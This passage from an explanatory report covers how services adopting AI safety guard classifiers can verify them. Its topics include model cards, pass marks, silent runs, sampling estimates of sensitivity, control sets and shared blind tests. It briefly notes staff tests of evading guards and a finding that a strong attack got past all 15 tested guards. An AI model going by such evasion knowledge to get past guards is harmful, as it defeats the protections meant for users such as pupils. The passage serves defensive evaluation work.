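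Developers also face no legal pressure comparable to the rules for laboratories, but they may lose users by staying silent. In the experience of François and colleagues, organisations routinely give up on child-safety tools because they can't evaluate them or work out how to integrate them.

### The burden on small developers

If adopters insisted on every item in the list, some small developers would probably stop releasing guards. One small release is sdmlai's *cyber-jev*, an English-language classifier for security threats such as phishing and prompt injection. The full model is 91 MB, and its undated Hugging Face page shows one contributor and two uploads. Its developer is unlikely to pay for hundreds of hours of labelling and attack testing.

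The loss could matter to adopters, since a guard for a neglected language or an unusual risk may exist only because one person built it. Large companies could absorb the cost of validation and might end up as the only suppliers. ROOST raises a similar concern that tightening laws on reporting abuse material without better tools might leave only established companies able to comply.

However, a developer doesn't have to run a test to be open about it. A one-person project could put this on its card (the details are invented):

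> One person assigned the labels, so there is no figure for agreement between labellers. The test set contains 400 harmful and 600 harmless English prompts from the same source as the training data, and the longest is 300 words. Repeatability, interference, evasion and other languages were not tested.

Writing this takes a few minutes and would keep the homework service from assuming that the guard can handle a 1,500-word essay. François and colleagues make the same argument about imperfect benchmarks. A card can describe whatever tests exist and their limits.

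The cyber-jev page already supplies some of this evidence, and doing so did not require a large team. It labels version 0.1 a "research preview", which warns adopters not to treat it as a finished product. It names 12 datasets, so adopters know where to start checking for overlap with a benchmark. It also has separate calibration files for the full model and a 23 MB compressed version.

"More information needed" in place of a test result, as on CompVis' card, could mean that nobody ran the test, that somebody ran it and didn't write it up, or that the result was bad. If nobody ran the test, "Not tested" is clearer. A developer that ran a test but won't publish the result should say so and give the reason.

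A model card that marks many items "not tested" may look worse than one that never mentions the tests. Adopters can remove that disadvantage by treating every missing item as untested. ROOST has built something similar into Coop, which displays a model card for each outside classifier it connects to, even if the fields are empty, so adopters can see what is missing without the developer having to do anything.

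Even when a model card discloses gaps in its evidence, someone still has to run the missing tests, and shared testing would spread the cost. ROOST has begun independent research, led by Rebecca Portnoff, into the accuracy of tools that detect child abuse images, and OpenAI calls for shared benchmarks of such tools in its card. A similar programme for text guards could measure repeatability and detection limits once for each guard, including those whose developers can't afford the tests.

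## The adopter's own check and the decision to adopt

Even a complete model card can't show how a guard performs on one adopter's messages. The adopter should first compare the guard's intended-use statement with its own plans, then set pass marks before testing, because lowering them is tempting once the results are in. It then runs the guard on live traffic without acting on the verdicts, has people label a sample, and decides whether to adopt the guard.

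### Verifying or establishing performance

Comparing the card's intended uses with the adopter's own takes minutes and can rule out a guard before anyone runs it. If the card doesn't cover long essays, for example, the homework service has to test the guard on them itself or choose another one.

The comparison also settles how much testing the adopter has to do. Under the laboratory rule, an adopter that uses a guard as released verifies the developer's figures, while one that changes the guard has to establish its performance anew:

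| What the adopter changes | Duty | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Verify | Measure accuracy on local traffic and run a few hundred messages twice |
| Threshold | Establish | Measure sensitivity, specificity and the detection limit again |
| Weights, by quantising them | Establish | Count changed verdicts in each category, then repeat the accuracy and detection-limit tests |
| Policy | Establish | Relabel the test messages under the new wording and repeat the tests |
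| Weights, by fine-tuning them | Establish | Repeat every test, including attempts at evasion |

The homework service wrote its own policy, so it has to establish how well the guard performs under that policy. Besides measuring accuracy, it could run 500 messages twice, insert 100 harmful passages into long essays, add textbook pages to 100 harmful and 100 harmless messages, and have two staff members spend a day trying to get past the guard. These tests are small, but they could reveal a serious weakness under the service's policy.

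After a small edit to the policy, the service can run the guard on the same 10,000 messages with the old and new wording and read those whose verdicts changed, instead of repeating all these tests. It should also write and test some messages that the edit is meant to affect, because a guard that failed to apply the new wording would change no verdicts.

### Setting pass marks

Red Hat's *Understanding evaluation collections in EvalHub* (2026) recommends setting a pass mark for each benchmark and another for their weighted average, and keeping both in a versioned file. In its example, a general-purpose language model falls short on two of six benchmarks but passes overall, with 61.4 against a mark of 55. However, the example's scores and weights give an average of 51.9, so the model should have failed. It is worth having a second person check the arithmetic before using the result to decide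 on a launch.

Even a correct average across categories is a poor test of a guard model, because good results on swearing could offset missed self-harm content. Each serious category therefore needs its own pass mark.

The homework service might require a sensitivity of at least 85%, a false-alarm rate of at most 2.5%, and a verdict within 300 milliseconds for 95% of messages. A limit on the average time would not be enough, because an average can hide long delays. When Red Hat tested a small guard on a laptop, the median time was 45 milliseconds, but one verdict in 20 took 294 milliseconds or more. The service could also require the guard to catch at least 95 of 100 self-harm messages that teachers write for the test, since a day's traffic may contain too few real ones to measure how reliably the guard catches them.

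The service also has to decide in advance whether the best estimate or the whole 95% interval must reach the mark. Requiring the whole interval takes many more labels.

### Running the guard silently

During a silent run, the guard classifies every message and the service records the verdict, the score and the time taken, but the chatbot behaves as before. Any existing guard stays switched on. A few weeks of traffic are better than one day, because pupils' questions cover different subjects over time. A service that hasn't launched could start with a small pilot at one school.

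Reviewers then label random samples of flagged and unflagged messages. The service should mix the two samples and hide the guard's verdicts from the reviewers. Because the reviewers will read children's messages, the service should also remove names, tell pupils and parents beforehand, and agree on what reviewers should do if they find a pupil in danger.

### Estimating sensitivity from two samples

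Suppose the guard flags 2,880 of the homework service's 100,000 messages in a day. Reviewers label 300 of the flagged messages and 2,000 of the others:

| | Messages | Labelled | Harmful in the sample | Estimated harmful in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,880 | 300 | 94 | 902 |
| Not flagged | 97,120 | 2,000 | 2 | 97 |

The estimated sensitivity is 902 / (902 + 97), or 90%. The false-alarm rate is about 2.0%, because the guard model flagged roughly 1,978 of the 99,000 harmless messages.

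The false-alarm rate is more reliable than the estimated sensitivity. Sampling error in the flagged messages puts the false-alarm rate between about 1.8% and 2.1%. But each miss in the sample represents about 49 misses in the day's traffic, so finding one instead of two would have raised the estimated sensitivity to 95%, and finding three would have lowered it to 86%. An exact 95% interval for 2 misses in 2,000 messages runs from 0.012% to 0.36%, or from about 12 to 351 missed messages in the day's traffic. Given sampling error in the misses alone, the sensitivity could therefore be roughly 72% to 99%.

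This is weak verification because the local result would be consistent with a claimed sensitivity of either 95% or 75%. Labelling 20,000 unflagged messages and finding 20 misses would narrow the sensitivity range to about 86% to 94%. At 30 seconds a message, the labelling would take one person 167 hours. The service could spread the work over ten weeks, as long as neither the guard nor the traffic changed much in that time.

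Labelling errors can distort the estimate more than sampling error does. If reviewers made the mistake described earlier, marking 1% of harmless messages as harmful, the estimated sensitivity would fall to about 46%. Two people should therefore label every message independently, with a third to settle disagreements. Labelling all 2,300 messages would take the first two about 38 hours combined.

### Why reviewing flags is not enough

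Reading only the flagged messages takes far less time, but the adopter can't learn from them how many harmful messages the guard missed. If the guard had let through another 2,000 harmful messages that day, its sensitivity would have been about 30%, yet the 2,880 flagged messages would have been the same.

In Red Hat's local test, a filter that searched for fixed patterns of text caught just 16.5% of the prompts it should have blocked. But 87% of the prompts it did block were correctly blocked, so anyone who read only those would probably have been satisfied.

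Misses are often easier to find among messages that scored just below the threshold. Suppose 3,120 of the unflagged messages scored between 0.1 and the threshold of 0.5, and the reviewers divide their 2,000 labels like this:

| Score | Messages | Labelled | Harmful in the sample | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 3,120 | 500 | 13 | 81 |
| Below 0.1 | 94,000 | 1,500 | 0 | 0 |

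The reviewers now have 13 missed messages to learn from instead of two, and the estimated sensitivity is 92%. They have to calculate each group's total separately, because treating the sample as 13 misses in 2,000 would give 631 misses in all and a sensitivity of only 59%.

Most of the labels still need to go to messages with low scores. If 1,500 of these are labeled and none is harmful, the true rate of harmful messages among them could still be up to about 0.2%. At that rate, the guard would have 188 more misses, and its sensitivity would fall to 77%. Sampling near the threshold also finds few misses if the guard is overconfident and scores most of them close to zero.

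For such a guard, or one that returns no score, a second guard can help choose which messages people label. Lee, Lee and colleagues observed in *SafeRoute* that small guards handle many inputs reliably and that only a small fraction need a larger model. The homework service could run a larger guard on the same messages and have people label more of those where the two disagree. People would still need to label a random sample of the rest, because both guards may miss the same things.

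### How much evidence each use needs

By its best estimates, the guard in the example meets the homework service's marks for sensitivity and false alarms. If the service had required the whole interval to be above 85%, the guard would have failed. The first standard seems reasonable here, because the main model may refuse a harmful request that the guard misses, and a pupil can ask staff to review a mistaken flag. Other uses need more evidence, or less:

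| Use | Worst likely result of an error | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting a queue that people will read in full | A harmful message waits longer | A few hundred local messages, to check that harmful ones move towards the front |
| Withholding an answer, with a right of appeal | A pupil loses time or sees something harmful | Local accuracy, results for each serious category, and tests of long and unusual messages |
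| Suspending accounts or reporting people | An innocent person faces a serious accusation | Positive predictive value on local flags, false alarms by group, and a person's review of every case |
| Acting as the only barrier to severe harm | Irreversible harm | All of the above, hundreds of harmful items per category, whole intervals above the pass marks, and outside testers who adapt their attacks |

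An adopter can start with a use that needs little evidence and collect more during that use. The homework service might spend a month using the guard only to decide which conversations staff read first, then let it withhold answers if its results on the labelled samples are good enough.

Penalties that increase with each flag need particular care. Newsroom America reports that ChatGPT now warns people who try to find child abuse material, removes the flagged conversation and pauses their access for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to account closure or a report to the authorities. If a homework service copied this system, the guard model might make the same mistake ten times during a pupil's long project on explosives, and those ten flags would be little better evidence of misuse than one.

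Few guards are likely to qualify as the only barrier to severe harm, since the strongest attack in the Joint Research Centre's tests got past all 15 guards on most harmful prompts. An adopter who faces determined attackers therefore needs another safeguard behind the guard, even if the guard does well on ordinary traffic.

### Findings that should stop adoption

Some findings should stop an adoption until somebody fixes the cause:

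- The developer advises against the planned use, or the guard can't process the language or length of the messages.
- The adopter reruns the developer's published test and gets a much worse result. The template may be wrong, or the copy of the guard may be faulty.
- Sensitivity for a serious category, such as self-harm, is clearly below its pass mark, whatever the average.
- Results are much worse for one group of users, and the adopter can't make up the difference in another way.
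- A trick that ordinary users could copy gets most harmful requests past the guard, and nothing else would stop them.
- Nobody has time to deal with the flags and appeals.

The low sensitivity of OpenAI's image classifier for abuse images tagged as Black, described earlier, makes the decision to adopt it difficult. François and colleagues point out that a team that knows where its classifier is weak can add other safeguards or send that content to human reviewers. An adopter that can do this has a good reason to go ahead, since the alternatives may be no better, but one that would rely on the classifier alone should not adopt it.

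According to ROOST, OpenAI requires organisations approved to use that classifier to have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. At two minutes per flag, the homework service's staff would need 96 hours to check each day's 2,880 flags. If they reviewed only appeals, and a tenth of the 1,978 wrongly flagged messages led to one, they would need less than seven hours.

### Control sets and version pinning

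After adoption, the service needs to know when the guard starts to behave differently. Medical laboratories use control samples to detect this kind of change in their tests. For yes/no tests, the Code of Federal Regulations generally requires a laboratory to run a positive and a negative control on each day it tests patients, and to get acceptable results from both before it reports any patient's result. The laboratory must also rerun the controls after a complete change of reagents or the replacement of a critical part.

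The homework service could keep a control set of 200 labelled messages, half of them harmful and many borderline. It would run the set every morning and after any change to the weights, policy, template, threshold or software. Laboratories must test controls the same way they test patient samples, so the service should send its control messages through every step that a pupil's message goes through, including any splitting of long essays. The control set should exclude the messages the service used to choose its threshold. Similarly, a laboratory that uses calibration material as a control must take it from a different batch from the one that set the cutoff.

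The service then needs to decide how many changed verdicts should trigger an investigation. If 0.2% of verdicts normally change between runs, independently of one another, three or more changes in 200 messages would occur by chance in fewer than 1% of runs. With daily runs, investigating whenever three or more verdicts change would lead to about three needless investigations a year.

Pinning a version means fixing which guard the service runs. If the guard is openly released, the adopter can store its own copy of the weights. If it is hosted, the adopter can request a dated version where one exists, such as OpenAI's omni-moderation-2024-09-26. A date in the name doesn't prove that the guard is unchanged, so the daily controls are still necessary. The service should also pin the template and the serving software, since either can alter verdicts.

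When a new version comes out, the service can run it silently beside the old one and label only the messages on which they disagree. Suppose there are 600 of these in a day:

| | Messages | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the new version flags | 400 | 60 | 340 |
| Only the old version flags | 200 | 20 | 180 |

The new version catches 40 more harmful messages and raises 160 more false alarms. Staff can decide whether that trade-off is worthwhile without estimating how many harmful messages both versions missed. However, the comparison does not measure the sensitivity of either version.

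Laboratory procedure manuals must also state what staff do if controls fail or a test system stops working. The homework service needs similar instructions for when the guard is down. It could pause the chatbot or limit it to low-risk subjects.

### Changes in traffic

A control set can't detect changes in what pupils write, because its messages stay the same. The daily number of flags can reveal such changes, but not when two of them cancel out. Suppose new slang for self-harm and drugs cuts the guard's hits from 902 to 451 a day, while a history topic adds 451 false alarms. The total would stay at 2,880 flags a day.

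Labelling 300 flags a week would reveal this problem, because the positive predictive value would fall from 31% to 16%. Labelling a weekly sample of unflagged messages would help show whether the guard was missing more messages than before, though with small samples this may take weeks. Teachers and pupils may notice new slang sooner, so the service should make it easy for them to report missed messages.

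Some changes will be too slow for anyone to notice. Laboratories have to verify the calibration of many tests at least every six months, even if nothing seems wrong. A sensible equivalent would be to repeat the full local check at the start of each school year and again halfway through.

### Exchanging blind test items

An adopter's own checks can miss its mistakes, because the same few people may write the policy, label the samples and build the control set. Laboratories reduce this problem through proficiency testing, in which an outside programme sends them samples without revealing the correct results. CMS lists enrolling in such a programme and participating successfully among the conditions for laboratories that run nonwaived tests.

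Chatbot operators could do something similar. Suppose ten education services each write and label 40 messages. A coordinator removes the labels and sends every service the 360 messages that the others wrote. Each service runs them through its live system and returns the verdicts. If one service gets many messages wrong that others with the same guard get right, its template or software is probably at fault. If all the services with that guard get the same messages wrong, the guard is more likely to be at fault.

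The exchange would also measure sensitivity with little labelling. If 180 of the 360 messages were harmful and the guard caught 162, the 95% interval for sensitivity would be about 85% to 94%, close to the interval from labelling 20,000 unflagged messages. But the result would apply to messages that staff wrote for a test, which may be easier or harder to catch than real ones.

The services would have to agree on what counts as harmful. They could limit the exchange to content that all ten policies treat alike, or attach a policy to each message if their guards accept one as input. They would also have to rewrite any real message that could identify a child, and retire the messages after each round so nobody could tune a guard to them.

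### What the ROOST Model Community does

The ROOST Model Community already shares some of the work, though it doesn't describe a blind exchange of this kind. Its project page says it holds office hours every two weeks, where adopters can talk directly to the developers of its models. ROOST shares evaluation results and sample datasets there too. Members compare notes on the models they run, and ROOST's examples include where coverage overlaps, where it has gaps and what it costs to run several models in sequence.

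The closest thing to a local check was a workshop that ROOST and Musubi scheduled for 27 October 2026. Ponak and colleagues invited adopters to bring a policy, run it across the community's models, see where the verdicts differed and share the findings with the community. Comparing models this way can quickly reveal ambiguous rules and difficult messages. It can't show which model is right unless people also label the messages, and several models may make the same mistake.

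Adopters without a policy can start from one of the community's "policy packs", which include OpenAI's teen safety policies and a policy on terrorist content from the Christchurch Call Foundation. ROOST warns that the packs vary in structure and advises adopters to check whether a pack works with their setup. A guard that performs well with one pack still needs testing with another.

Membership of the community doesn't replace testing either. Its published definition of an open safety model covers cost, deployment and purpose, and partner models must meet further eligibility criteria, but no general standard can show that a guard suits a particular school. After a hackathon at which some teams evaluated gpt-oss-safeguard, ROOST wrote that even high-performing models are not perfect for every context.

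Adopters can also publish what they find. InfoQ (2026) reports that any Hugging Face user can now submit evaluation results for a model, which appear on its model card labeled as community results. The first benchmarks in the system test general knowledge and reasoning, so guards would need their own. Developers can also hide results for their models, which makes the system an unreliable source of unfavorable results. Adopters who find a serious weakness should therefore also publish it somewhere the developer doesn't control.
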